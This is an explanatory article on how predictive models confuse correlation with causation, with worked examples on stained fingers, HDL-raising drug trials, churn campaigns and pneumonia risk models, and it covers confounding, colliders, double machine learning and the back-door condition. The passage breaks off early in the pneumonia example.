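# Acting on what a predictive model has learned: when correlations are mistaken for causes

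## Predicting an outcome and changing it

A predictive model is a function fitted to data to estimate an outcome in cases like those it was trained on. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients will deteriorate, and lenders use them to estimate which borrowers will default. The model's input variables, such as age, blood pressure, income or the pixels of a scan, are called features. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) defines causal inference, by contrast, as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions, where intervening means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it takes.

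A model can predict very well from features that have no influence on the outcome. This does no harm when people want only the prediction. It becomes a problem when someone finds out which features the model relies on and tries to change the outcome by changing those features in the world.

Statistics teachers often use yellow fingers and lung cancer to illustrate the difference between predicting an outcome and changing it. An undated lecture slide, *What is “Cause” Anyway?*, compares the probability of lung cancer given yellow fingers with the probability of lung cancer if somebody *sets* the fingers to yellow. The first probability is high because smoking both stains the fingers with tar and causes lung cancer. Painting a non-smoker's fingers yellow doesn't change their risk of lung cancer.

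### The example in numbers

In an invented population of 1,000 people, half smoke. Four hundred of the smokers have stained fingers, as do 100 of the non-smokers, who perhaps roll cigarettes for others or work with dyes. Twenty per cent of smokers and two per cent of non-smokers fall ill, whether or not their fingers are stained.

| Group | People | Fall ill |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers, stained fingers | 400 | 80 |
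| Smokers, clean fingers | 100 | 20 |
| Non-smokers, stained fingers | 100 | 2 |
| Non-smokers, clean fingers | 400 | 8 |

Now suppose the records show only whether each person has stained fingers and whether they fall ill. Training a model means choosing the function with the smallest error on the data, and a common measure of error is the squared difference between output and outcome. The model must give the same output, q, for all 500 people with stained fingers. Of these, 82 fall ill and 418 do not, so the error is 82(1 − q)² + 418q², which is smallest at q = 82/500, or 16.4%. For clean fingers, the same calculation gives 28/500, or 5.6%. These are conditional probabilities, written P(y|x): how often outcome y occurs among cases in which someone observes x. Adding features to x or using a more flexible function can fit the data more closely, but the model is still trained to estimate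 P(y|x).

The model has some predictive value. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random ill person above a random healthy one (with ties counting half), is 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing. If someone sees that stains go with nearly triple the risk and gives everyone soap to remove them, the number of cases does not change. If cleaning people's fingers brought their risk to 5.6%, there would be 56 cases among a thousand people, but there are still 110, with 100 among the smokers and 10 among the others.

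Planning the soap campaign required P(y|do(x)), the probability of y when someone sets x from outside. Here it is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%. The weights are 0.5 because half of the people whose fingers have just been washed smoke, compared with one in five of those whose fingers were already clean. The campaign also makes the model inaccurate, since it now outputs 5.6% for everyone, about half the true rate. If the same thousand people had never smoked, there would have been 20 cases, provided that smoking accounts for the whole difference between smokers and non-smokers.

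*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives the most extreme example of the difference between predicting an outcome and changing it. A hidden variable U is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and both X and Y copy it. Someone who observes X = 1 can be certain that Y = 1, but if they force X to 1, Y is still 1 only with probability p.

Stained fingers predict death among smokers. *Tobacco Stained Fingers and Its Association with Death and Hospital Admission* (John, Louis and colleagues, 2015) followed 143 smokers from a Swiss hospital for a median of 5.5 years. Of the 73 with stains, 43 died, compared with 26 of the 70 without, giving a hazard ratio (roughly, the ratio of the death rates) of 1.6. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, amount smoked, cancer, diabetes and harmful drinking, the ratio was 0.8, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 1.4, so no sign of a link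 remained. The link with readmission to hospital remained after adjustment, also with a ratio of 1.6, but that doesn't show that washing off the stains would keep smokers out of hospital. The researchers point to frailty as a possible explanation, which they had not measured and so could not adjust for.

### Why more data does not settle it

Adding a column for smoking to the records helps, but only someone who already knows something about cigarettes can use it properly. The missing column therefore doesn't fully explain why the soap campaign failed.

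Exactly the same table could also come from a world in which stained fingers make people take up smoking, and smoking makes them ill. As before, 80% of people with stained fingers and 20% of those with clean fingers would smoke, and illness would follow smoking at the same rates. But in that world, washing everyone's fingers would reduce smoking to 20% and illness to 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%, which is the 56 cases that the campaign hoped for. The table can't distinguish this world from the real one, and neither could a million more rows. We can rule out the imagined world because we know from elsewhere how fingers get stained. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* makes the same point about regression, that the same coefficient can arise from quite different causal structures.

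Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, states this as a principle. Correlation, regression and conditional probability can be defined from the joint distribution of the observed variables, that is, from how often each combination of values occurs, but influence, effect and confounding cannot. The joint distribution of symptoms and diseases does not determine whether curing the symptom would cure the disease, so every causal conclusion from observational data depends on some causal assumption that those data cannot test. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, distinguish three layers of questions: seeing, doing and imagining how things would have gone otherwise. They place supervised learning, the training of models on labelled examples, in the layer of seeing. They proved that for almost all causal systems,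 information from one layer does not determine the answers in the layers above. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) adds that in worst-case families of systems the missing information is large even with unlimited observations, which is one reason why training on observations alone may not teach a model to predict the effects of interventions.

P(y|x) and P(y|do(x)) are equal under some conditions. The simplest, which Pearl derives, is that the background factors that influence the outcome are independent of whatever determined x. Randomised trials create this independence on purpose. If a coin toss had decided whose fingers got stained, the model would have output about 11% for both groups, and its reader would have had no reason to wash off the stains.

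Establishing a cause does not always require a trial. No researcher has ever assigned people to smoke, yet smoking's role in lung cancer is beyond doubt. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) recounts the argument. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at about nine times the rate of non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected that some gene might cause both the habit and the cancer. A 1959 reply showed that such a gene, if it existed, would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain away the difference, which seemed implausible. Geneticists later found variants on chromosome 15 that affect both smoking and lung cancer. For a fixed level of smoking, two copies raise the odds of the disease by a factor of 1.7. So Fisher was right about the gene but wrong about how much it could explain. Researchers settled the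 question by combining the data with an outside argument about how strong a hidden common cause could be.

### Causal graphs

Researchers write such assumptions down as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Pearl traces these graphs to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in the 1920s faced the problem that equations don't show which variable is the cause. If x is the severity of a disease and y that of a symptom, one can write y = βx + u, where u is everything else that affects the symptom. This can be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β, which looks as if the symptom caused the disease. An arrow from x to y rules out that reading. Missing arrows are the stronger assumptions, because each one rules out a direct effect, whereas a drawn arrow allows an effect of any size.

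The intervention do(x) replaces the equation that normally determines x with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the diagram, this removes every arrow pointing into x. In the fingers example, arrows run from smoking to both stains and illness. Washing removes the arrow into stains, but it doesn't affect illness because no arrow leads there from stains.

Smoking is a confounder in this graph, a common cause of a feature and the outcome that makes the two move together. In *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, a primer for dental researchers, Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026) give the example that people with more bookshelves have less gum disease, because money and education lead to both books and dental care. A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on the outcome. Rain makes cars skid by making the road wet, so the wetness of the road is a mediator.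 Features can also be effects of the outcome. A rash is an excellent predictor of measles because measles causes it, but covering the rash with make-up does not cure the disease. A collider is a common effect of two variables. Burnt toast and house fires both set off the smoke alarm. The two are normally unrelated, but when the alarm is ringing, a fire is less likely if there is burnt toast. Anyone who looks only at cases with a ringing alarm will therefore find a correlation between toast and fire, even though there is no causal link between them.

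*FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) examined how a predictive model treats features in these positions. It simulated data from five small graphs, so the true effect of every intervention was known. It then trained a standard tree-based model on each data set and used SHAP, the best-known family of attribution methods, to measure how much the model relied on each feature. The five graphs yield six kinds of feature.

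| Position of the feature | Does the model rely on it? | Would setting it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause of the outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Mediator | Yes | Yes |
| Cause that acts only through a mediator, with the mediator also among the features | Hardly | Yes |
| Shares a confounder with the outcome, with the confounder also among the features | Hardly | No |
| Effect of the outcome | Yes | No |
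| Collider, a joint effect of the outcome and another feature | Yes | No |

All four combinations of yes and no occur. The answer in the reliance column also depends on which other variables are in the data. Stained fingers belong in the fourth row when the records include smoking. If the records leave out smoking, the model relies heavily on stained fingers, even though they have no more effect on the lungs than before.

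### What people read when they read a model

People interpret simple linear models by reading their coefficients, the weights by which a model multiplies its features. For more complicated models, they use feature attributions, which give each feature a number for how much it contributed to an output, or counterfactual explanations, which state what input changes would have changed the output ("with a higher income, the model would have approved this loan"). In neural networks, researchers can also examine attention weights, which govern how much a language model draws on each earlier piece of a text as it processes the next. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads some piece of information from a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They also look for internal features, which are directions or units inside the network that respond to something recognisable.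 To find these, they often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

All of these come out of the model. When they work, they directly support claims about what the model computes or represents and what its output depends on. A claim about the world, by contrast, concerns what would change the outcome in reality. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, note that "explanation" in this field generally means understanding "how a model works, not how the world works".

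The claim about the model is itself causal, but it is easy to test. *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models* (2024) explains that only the inputs can cause the output, the output cannot affect the inputs, and no hidden confounder affects both. Anyone with access to the model can therefore change an input and run it again. However, this changes only the data given to the model. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) therefore uses "variable" for the thing in the world and "feature" for the model's input, and intervening on a feature means only feeding in a different value. Unticking the box for stained fingers lowers the output from 16.4% to 5.6%, but the patient's fingers are still stained.

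Clinicians can easily mistake an explanation of a model's prediction for an explanation of the disease. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post from a British research hub on healthcare AI, describes a doctor who learns that a model has flagged a patient for sepsis and that low blood pressure contributed most. The doctor naturally fits this into an explanation of what the infection is doing to the body. That explanation may be true, but the attribution shows only that the model used the blood pressure reading. The post also describes a model that correctly classified a brain scan as showing a tumour while relying on the eyeball, which in a sense caused the classification but did not cause the tumour.

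We can ask what a model's output depends on, what goes with the outcome in the data, and what would change the outcome. Any two of these questions can have different answers, and Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) simulate each of these differences in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*. In one simulation, they trained a model to predict a random number from 20 columns of other random numbers. Because there was so little data, the model learned chance patterns, and SHAP correctly showed that its output depended on many of the columns. But none of the columns was related to the target, and scrambling them did not change the model's accuracy on fresh data.

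Their other simulation is more worrying because the model predicts well. They generated data from a causal graph in which every direct effect has size 1, and fitted a linear model with five features. It accounted for 94% of the variation in the outcome, with coefficients of 0.329, 0.323, −0.327, 0.342 and 0.334. Only the first two features are causes of the outcome. A graph in which the fourth and fifth features are effects of the outcome, and the third is another cause of the fourth, would produce this pattern. The features would then give three equally noisy estimates of the outcome (the sum of its two causes, the fourth feature minus the third, and the fifth). Averaging these gives the best prediction, so every coefficient is about a third in size. Someone using the coefficients to decide what to change would rate all five features about equally, though changing the last three would not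 affect the outcome. The coefficients of the two causes are also only about a third the size of their direct effects.

### Tasks that need only a prediction

None of this is a defect in the models. Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2020), in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, warn that neither the parameters nor the predictions of ordinary prediction models bear a causal reading, and add that for many applications this is perfectly acceptable. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, explain which applications those are. One official in a drought must decide whether to pay for a rain dance; another, who sees clouds, must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Write X₀ for the decision, Y for the rain and π for the payoff. Then

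dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀).

The last factor, ∂Y/∂X₀, is the effect of the decision on the rain. The value of a rain dance depends entirely on this effect, because dancing has no direct benefit. For an umbrella the effect is zero, so only the first term remains. That term is the umbrella's direct benefit, which depends on how likely rain is. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can therefore rely on anything that correlates with rain, without knowing what causes it.

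For such tasks, a modeller may even distort the coefficients on purpose. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a regression that estimates one coefficient as 1 ± 0.001 and another as 4 ± 10. The second estimate is so noisy that shrinking it, perhaps to zero, could well improve predictions for new cases. Machine-learning methods routinely shrink coefficients by penalizing large ones. The shrunken coefficient is useful for prediction but provides little information about the feature itself.

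Their example concerns hip and knee replacements among older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance program. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year gains little from it. They predicted death from 3,305 features in the insurance claims, and calculated that giving the operations of the riskiest tenth to eligible patients of medium risk would avert 10,512 futile procedures and redirect 158 million dollars a year. They didn't need to know why any feature was associated with death, because they weren't proposing to change the features. They did have to exclude deaths in the first month after surgery, because the surgery itself may have caused some of them.

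## Confounded and redundant features mistaken for causes

In the stained-fingers example, one missing column was enough to mislead the campaigners. Most models have many features, and someone reading a chart of them may interpret some correctly and others incorrectly. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues demonstrate this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* by simulating customers of an invented subscription company. They generated the customers from a known causal graph, so they could set any feature to a chosen value, rerun the simulation and count the renewals. They trained a model on data from 10,000 customers with XGBoost, a popular method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. They used the attribution method SHAP to plot how the predicted chance of renewal changed with each of eight features. Five of these features are enough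 to illustrate everything that went right and wrong.

| Feature | Predicted chance of renewal as the feature rises | True effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs the customer reported | Rises | None |
| Discount | Falls | Slightly more renewals |
| Advertising aimed at the customer | Rises | None |
| Regional economy | Rises | More renewals |
| Sales calls | Rises, but too little | More renewals |

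Discounts and bug reports have misleading correlations with renewal because the company has no record of how much each customer needs the product. Salespeople offer bigger discounts to customers who seem uninterested. Under the program's equations, a customer with a need score of −1 gets an average discount of 31%, and one with a score of +1 gets 19%. The difference in need makes the higher-need customer's odds of renewing about twelve times higher, while the extra discount raises the lower-need customer's odds by only about 4%. Customers with large discounts therefore renew less often, even though the discounts slightly increase their odds of renewing.

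Need has the opposite effect with bug reports. Customers who need the product use it more, run into more bugs and are more likely to report them. Reporting a bug doesn't affect renewal, but each bug a customer encounters lowers the odds of renewing by just under 2%.

Advertising is a different case, because the company does record everything that matters. In the simulation, ad spending depends on how much a customer uses the product and how recently the product was upgraded, plus a little randomness. Usage and recent upgrades both raise renewals, and ad spending is highest just after an upgrade, when customers are most likely to renew anyway. The ad spending column therefore summarises two causes of renewal. XGBoost applies regularisation, a preference for simpler models that guards against fitting noise, so it tends to use one column where that column can replace several. This makes the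 predictions more reliable, but it shifts credit from usage and upgrades to ad spending.

The error about bugs is easy to catch because no company would deliberately add bugs to its product. But most managers would believe that advertising brings renewals. Dillon and colleagues point out that the company might have discovered this mistake only after spending the money on advertising.

The model estimates the economy's effect correctly because the program draws that feature independently of everything else. No other column carries the same information, and no hidden variable influences both the economy and renewal. The company can't change the economy, however. Sales calls also have no confounder, but they lead to further interactions with the customer, which are recorded in another column. The model attributes part of the calls' effect to those interactions. When Dillon and colleagues trained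 a model on sales calls alone, its plot came much closer to the true effect.

### Double machine learning

If the data include the confounders, there are ways to separate their influence from the feature's. Dillon and colleagues use double machine learning, which works with any predictive method. Let X be ad spending, Y renewal, and W the possible confounders.

1. Train a model m to predict X from W, and keep what it fails to predict: r_X = X − m(W).
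2. Train a model g to predict Y from W, and keep what it fails to predict: r_Y = Y − g(W).
3. Fit a line that predicts r_Y from r_X. Its slope, Σ r_X r_Y / Σ r_X², estimates the average effect of X on Y.

The method relies on small random variations in the data. In the simulation, a customer's advertising includes their usage multiplied by a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99. Usage and upgrades cannot predict that factor, so the variation it causes ends up in r_X. If advertising worked, customers who got slightly more of it than expected would renew slightly more often than expected. Dillon and colleagues found no sign of this, with a p-value of 0.85. If advertising had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero 85% of the time.

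Here we know the effect is zero because the program's equation for renewal multiplies ad spending by zero. A real company couldn't conclude that from a high p-value alone. When spending follows the confounders this closely, very little accidental variation remains, so the data may not reveal a modest effect.

The same procedure fails badly for discounts. It estimates a large negative effect even with all the other recorded features as controls. Product need is not among the controls, so the part of the discount that the controls don't predict still reflects it. Someone who didn't know the causal graph couldn't tell from the output that the advertising estimate is sound and the discount estimate is not.

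Sales calls work partly through interactions, so an analyst who wants the calls' full effect must not control for interactions. To estimate the effect of advertising, the analyst must control for usage and upgrades. The choice depends on which features cause which, and the data show only that the columns overlap. Dillon and colleagues advise that when in doubt, controlling for a feature is generally safer, because unnecessary controls tend to hide or split up effects, while missing controls tend to create effects that don't exist. This advice is reasonable for confounders and mediators but wrong for colliders, where the control itself can create a correlation, as with the burnt toast and the smoke alarm.

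The remedy for hidden confounders is some kind of randomisation. If the company cannot randomise a treatment, it may still be able to randomise a nudge towards it, for instance by emailing a random group of customers suggesting they try a new function. Economists call such a nudge an instrumental variable. Any difference in renewals between customers who did and didn't get the email must then come from the email. If the email affects renewals only by getting people to try the function, the company can use that difference to estimate the function's effect.

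### The back-door condition

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, set out when a model's dependence on a feature does match the feature's effect in the world. They begin with the partial dependence plot, a common chart for inspecting models. To draw it, one sets a feature to the value x for every case in the data, leaves the other features c as they were, and averages the model's outputs g:

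PD(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ g(x, cᵢ)

Pearl had derived a formula for the average outcome after an intervention, which is

E[Y | do(x)] = Σ_c E[Y | x, c] P(c).

These are the same calculation if g(x, c) equals the true average outcome for cases with those features. In the stained-fingers example, the plot for a model with a column for smoking would be flat at 11%, the true rate after the soap campaign.

Pearl's formula requires the other features to satisfy the back-door condition. A back-door path connects the feature to the outcome through a chain of arrows, pointing in any direction, that begins with an arrow *into* the feature. Such paths usually run through a common cause. The condition has two parts:

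- The feature must not affect any of the others.
- The others must block every back-door path. Including a common cause or an intermediate step blocks a path. A collider blocks its path without help, and including the collider or one of its effects opens the path again.

If the feature is an effect of the outcome, as a rash is of measles, no choice of other features will do.

Zhao and Hastie list three requirements for a causal reading: a model close to the real relationship, enough knowledge of the subject to establish the back-door condition, and a suitable chart. The advertising example shows that the first is harder to meet than it looks. The back-door condition holds because ad spending affects none of the other features, and usage and upgrades block all its back-door paths. But the model still relies on ad spending. The training data include hardly any customers with heavy advertising,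 low usage and no recent upgrade, so errors about them barely affect the training loss, although anyone considering a larger advertising budget needs accurate predictions for these customers.

Zhao and Hastie use partial dependence plots to estimate the effect of air pollution on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that pollution does not affect the other features, such as crime and the age of the houses, and that these features block every back-door path. With three kinds of model, the predicted price hardly changes until nitrogen oxides reach about 0.67 parts per ten million, after which it drops. They leave open whether the drop is causal or due to some remaining confounder. In another example, using 39,797 news articles, articles with emotional titles had up to 30% more shares, but the partial dependence plot suggests an effect of at most 10%. They regard such plots as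 a source of hypotheses and do not think they should replace randomised experiments or carefully designed observational studies.

### The Table 2 fallacy

A model used to estimate how a car's country of origin affects its fuel economy violates the first part of the condition if it includes engine size, because origin influences engine size. Zhao and Hastie look at 398 car models from 1970 to 1982. Japanese cars went much further on a gallon than American ones, whose engines were on average more than twice as large. With engine size and the other features held fixed, the Japanese cars had only a slight advantage. Both comparisons are correct, but only the overall one includes the effect of choosing to build smaller engines.

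In medicine, *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) describes how readers confuse these two kinds of effect. The first table in an epidemiological paper usually describes the participants, and the second often lists the adjusted coefficients of every variable in a regression. DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy* explains that, in the simplest case of one exposure and one confounder, the controls that make the exposure's coefficient causal don't do the same for the confounder's coefficient.

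Westreich and Greenland's example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the ten-year risk of stroke, with smoking and age as controls:

log odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ HIV + β₂ smoking + β₃ age

In their causal graph, age affects smoking, both affect the chance of HIV infection (perhaps by weakening the immune system), and all three affect stroke. The coefficient β₁ then gives the total effect of HIV. But β₂ gives only the part of smoking's effect that does not run through HIV, and β₃ leaves out age's effects through smoking and HIV. An official planning a campaign against smoking needs smoking's total effect, which is not in the table.

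Suppose that an unmeasured variable, U, affects both smoking and stroke, but affects HIV only through smoking. The HIV coefficient remains sound because controlling for smoking blocks the path through U, but U confounds the smoking coefficient. Less obviously, U also biases the age coefficient. Imagine that U is chronic stress, and that stress and age both make people more likely to smoke. Among people who smoke equally, the younger ones will tend to be more stressed, which makes the effect of age look too small. The analysts can't drop smoking from the model, because they need it to estimate the effect of HIV.

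The same goes for interaction terms, which let the effect of one variable depend on another. If HIV raises the odds of stroke more among smokers than among non-smokers, the reason could be U. In that case the difference is real, but persuading smokers to quit would not reduce the effect of HIV on their odds of stroke.

Westreich and Greenland recommend a separate model for each effect of interest. *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy*, a later analysis of nearly three million Californian births, notes that the practice they criticised remains common. The same mistake is easy to make on a larger scale with predictive models. In the HIV study, the researchers at least chose the controls to make one coefficient meaningful. People who build a model for prediction choose its features for accuracy, so none of its coefficients may have the right controls.

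### Raising HDL cholesterol

Doctors estimate the risk of heart disease with equations in which a high level of HDL cholesterol, often called "good" cholesterol, lowers the estimate. The evidence for including it is strong. *Major Lipids, Apolipoproteins, and Risk of Vascular Disease* (Emerging Risk Factors Collaboration, 2009) pooled records of about 300,000 people. After adjustment for other risk factors, each additional 15 mg/dl of HDL cholesterol was associated with a 22% lower rate of coronary heart disease. A protective effect was also biologically plausible, since HDL particles carry cholesterol from the tissues back to the liver.

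Drug companies therefore developed drugs that block CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL and into other particles. Torcetrapib was the first to reach a large trial. In *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) randomised 15,067 patients, all on a statin, to torcetrapib or a placebo. After a year, HDL cholesterol had risen by 72% and LDL cholesterol, which does cause heart disease, had fallen by 25%. Any standard risk equation would have predicted a large benefit from these changes. Instead, cardiovascular events rose by 25% and deaths by 58% (93 deaths with the drug, 59 without), and the company stopped the trial early.

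This did not settle whether HDL protects the heart, because torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mmHg, which could have hidden a benefit. Three more trials tested drugs that block the same protein with much less effect on blood pressure: Schwartz, Olsson and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Dalcetrapib in Patients with a Recent Acute Coronary Syndrome*; Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues (2017), in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*; and the REVEAL Collaborative Group (2017), in *Effects of Anacetrapib in Patients with Atherosclerotic Vascular Disease*.

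| Drug | Patients | HDL cholesterol | LDL or similar cholesterol | Rate of main outcome, drug against placebo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | +72% | −25% | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | +31 to 40% | Little change | 1.04 (0.93 to 1.16) |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | +133% | −31% | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Anacetrapib | 30,449 | +104% | −18% | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97) |

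Dalcetrapib comes closest to a clean test, because it raised HDL cholesterol and did little else. It had no detectable benefit.

Over a median of about four years, 10.8% of patients taking anacetrapib had a major coronary event, compared with 11.8% on placebo, but the rise in HDL cholesterol is unlikely to be the reason. The drug raised it by 43 mg/dl, which would have cut the event rate by about half if the association in the pooled records were causal. Anacetrapib also lowered non-HDL cholesterol, which includes LDL, by 17 mg/dl. In the statin trials, lowering LDL cholesterol by 39 mg/dl reduced vascular events by about a fifth, so a fall of 17 mg/dl should reduce them by around 10%, close to the observed 9%. The null result for evacetrapib is harder to explain this way, because that drug also lowered LDL cholesterol, though its trial lasted only about half as long.

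Geneticists had reached a similar conclusion using Mendelian randomisation, which treats inherited gene variants as instrumental variables. Chance largely determines which variants a child inherits, so people with a variant that raises HDL cholesterol should not differ systematically from others in diet, exercise or income. In *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012) studied a variant in the gene LIPG that raises HDL cholesterol by about 5.5 mg/dl and barely affects other blood fats. Based on the usual association between HDL cholesterol and heart attacks, they expected carriers to have 13% lower odds of a heart attack. In 20,913 cases and 95,407 controls, carriers had practically the same odds as non-carriers (odds ratio 0.99, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.11).

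They then combined 14 variants that affect HDL cholesterol into a score. A genetic increase of one standard deviation gave an odds ratio of 0.93, compared with 0.62 for the same difference in ordinary observational data. The confidence interval, from 0.68 to 1.26, is too wide to exclude a small benefit. The same method found a strong effect for LDL cholesterol, with an odds ratio of 2.13, so it could detect a cause. Mendelian randomisation assumes that the variants affect the heart only through the cholesterol in question, but the drug trials do not rely on that assumption and their results agree.

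HDL cholesterol can stay in the risk equations because it still helps to identify people who are likely to have a heart attack. The trials tested only the amount of cholesterol in HDL particles, so some other property of the particles might still matter.

### Customers who are likely to leave

Phone companies have also tried to keep customers by changing something that predicts whether they will leave. Earlier research had found that customers who overspend because they are on an unsuitable plan are more likely to leave, which suggested that moving them to a better plan would keep them. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, by Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, reports a test of this idea with a South American mobile provider. The experiment included 64,147 customers who would have saved money on a plan with a higher monthly fee, of whom 10,058 were randomly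 assigned to a control group. The company phoned the other 54,089, recommended a better plan and offered $15 of extra credit a month for three months to those who accepted.

Over the next three months, 6.4% of the control group left the company, compared with 10.0% of those assigned to get a call. That is roughly 1,900 additional departures. The experiment shows that trying to move customers to a better plan made them more likely to leave. It reveals little about the effect of being on a better plan, because only 828 customers accepted the offer.

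Ascarza and colleagues suggest two reasons for the harm. The call may have disturbed customers' inertia, and once they were thinking about switching plans, they might also look at competitors. Consistent with this, 8.2% of those who rejected the offer later changed plans within the company, compared with 6.5% of the control group, and a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the kinds of customer who reject offers. The call may also have reminded people how much they had been overpaying. The harm was greater among customers whose spending varied a lot (4.8 percentage points, against 2.7 for the others) or was falling (4.6, against 2.4 for those whose spending was rising). Variable spending and falling spending both predict that a customer will leave, so the campaign did the most damage among customers already at risk.

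The company could easily have missed this because, among the 828 customers who accepted, only 5.9% left, compared with 6.4% of the control group. That comparison is misleading because these customers had chosen to accept, and people who are planning to leave have little reason to take an upgrade.

The value of a retention campaign depends on its effect on whether customers leave, but companies often choose whom to contact by predicted risk of leaving. Unlike in the earlier examples, nobody is trying to change the features. The mistake is to assume that the customers most likely to leave are also the ones an offer is most likely to persuade to stay.

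*Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) compared choosing customers for a retention offer by their risk of leaving with choosing them by their estimated response to the offer. It drew on two field experiments, described in the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*. A North American membership organisation added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a telecoms company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit. Ascarza used the results to estimate how strongly different kinds of customer respond. She then simulated both targeting rules on the two datasets, as Grewal (2019) explains in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*. Choosing customers by estimated response led to departure rates 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points lower than choosing them by risk. In some cases, contacting the riskiest customers drove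 more of them away.

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, made a similar comparison in two experiments with over 53,000 students at the City University of New York. The university sent randomly chosen students texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for financial aid. In 2017 this raised the share who filed by the deadline from 37% to 43%. To find out who benefited most, they estimated

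τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

where Y(1) is whether a student would file with the reminders, Y(0) whether they would file without them, and X what the university knew about the student. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same student. But chance decided who got the reminders, so the difference in filing between similar students with and without them estimates τ(x).

Because treatment was randomised, they could also evaluate targeting rules that the university had never used. For each rule, they took the students whose actual treatment happened to match it and weighted them to represent all students. They built each rule on nine tenths of the 2017 data and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times. Sending reminders to a random half of the students would achieve half of the total benefit. Choosing the half with the highest estimated effects achieved about 68%. Choosing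 the students least likely to file, who might seem to need reminders most, did very poorly, while choosing those most likely to file did well.

One reason is that some students had dropped out by the time the reminders went out, and reminders had less effect on them. Another is that if a reminder raised every student's odds of filing by the same proportion, say 30%, the students in the middle would gain the most. A 5% chance of filing would rise to 6.4%, a 50% chance to 56.5%, and a 95% chance to 96.1%. Athey and colleagues got their best results from a rule based on this idea. It starts with a prediction of who will file without a reminder, then uses the experiment to estimate how the reminder's effect depends on that prediction. The rule achieved around 75% of the benefit with half of the reminders.

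Predictions of the outcome are sometimes more useful for targeting than direct estimates of the effect. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) gives an example from advertising. A model that predicted who would buy without seeing an ad was better for choosing targets than a model of the ad's effect, because the features that predicted buying also predicted how people would respond to the ad. Effects are often small and hard to estimate, so a precise prediction of a related quantity can be more useful than a noisy estimate of the effect itself.

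Contacting people at high risk can also work. In *Target the Ego or Target the Group*, a telecoms provider phoned a random selection of the customers it thought likely to leave, and the calls lowered their rate of leaving by 1.9 percentage points from 17.2%. This does not show that they were the best customers to call. A company may also not want to keep as many customers as possible, because offers cost money and some customers bring in more than others. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* therefore ranks customers by how much an offer would add to profit after its cost. In two field experiments, campaigns that used this ranking were significantly more profitable than those that used competing models.

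## Models trained on the results of earlier decisions

A phone company can see how customers behave when nobody calls them. Hospitals rarely see how patients do without treatment, because doctors treat the patients they worry about and the records show what happened afterwards. A model trained on those records estimates each patient's risk under the care that similar patients used to get. Someone deciding whether to give that care also needs to know the risk without it.

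Write T = 1 for a treatment and T = 0 for its absence, and let π₀(x) be the share of past patients with features x who received it. If doctors chose among patients with the same features for reasons unrelated to their prospects, the model learns

P(Y | x) = π₀(x) · P(Y | x, do(T = 1)) + (1 − π₀(x)) · P(Y | x, do(T = 0)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they stay at home and 5% die if they go to intensive care. Doctors have always sent nine out of ten of these patients to intensive care, so their recorded death rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. If 11% of other pneumonia patients die, asthma looks protective. A hospital that sends asthmatic patients home because their estimated risk is low will raise their death rate to 30%.

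### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s research project that came close to this mistake. Several institutions wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Outpatient care would save money and is safer for low-risk patients. Neural networks made the best predictions, reaching an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features.

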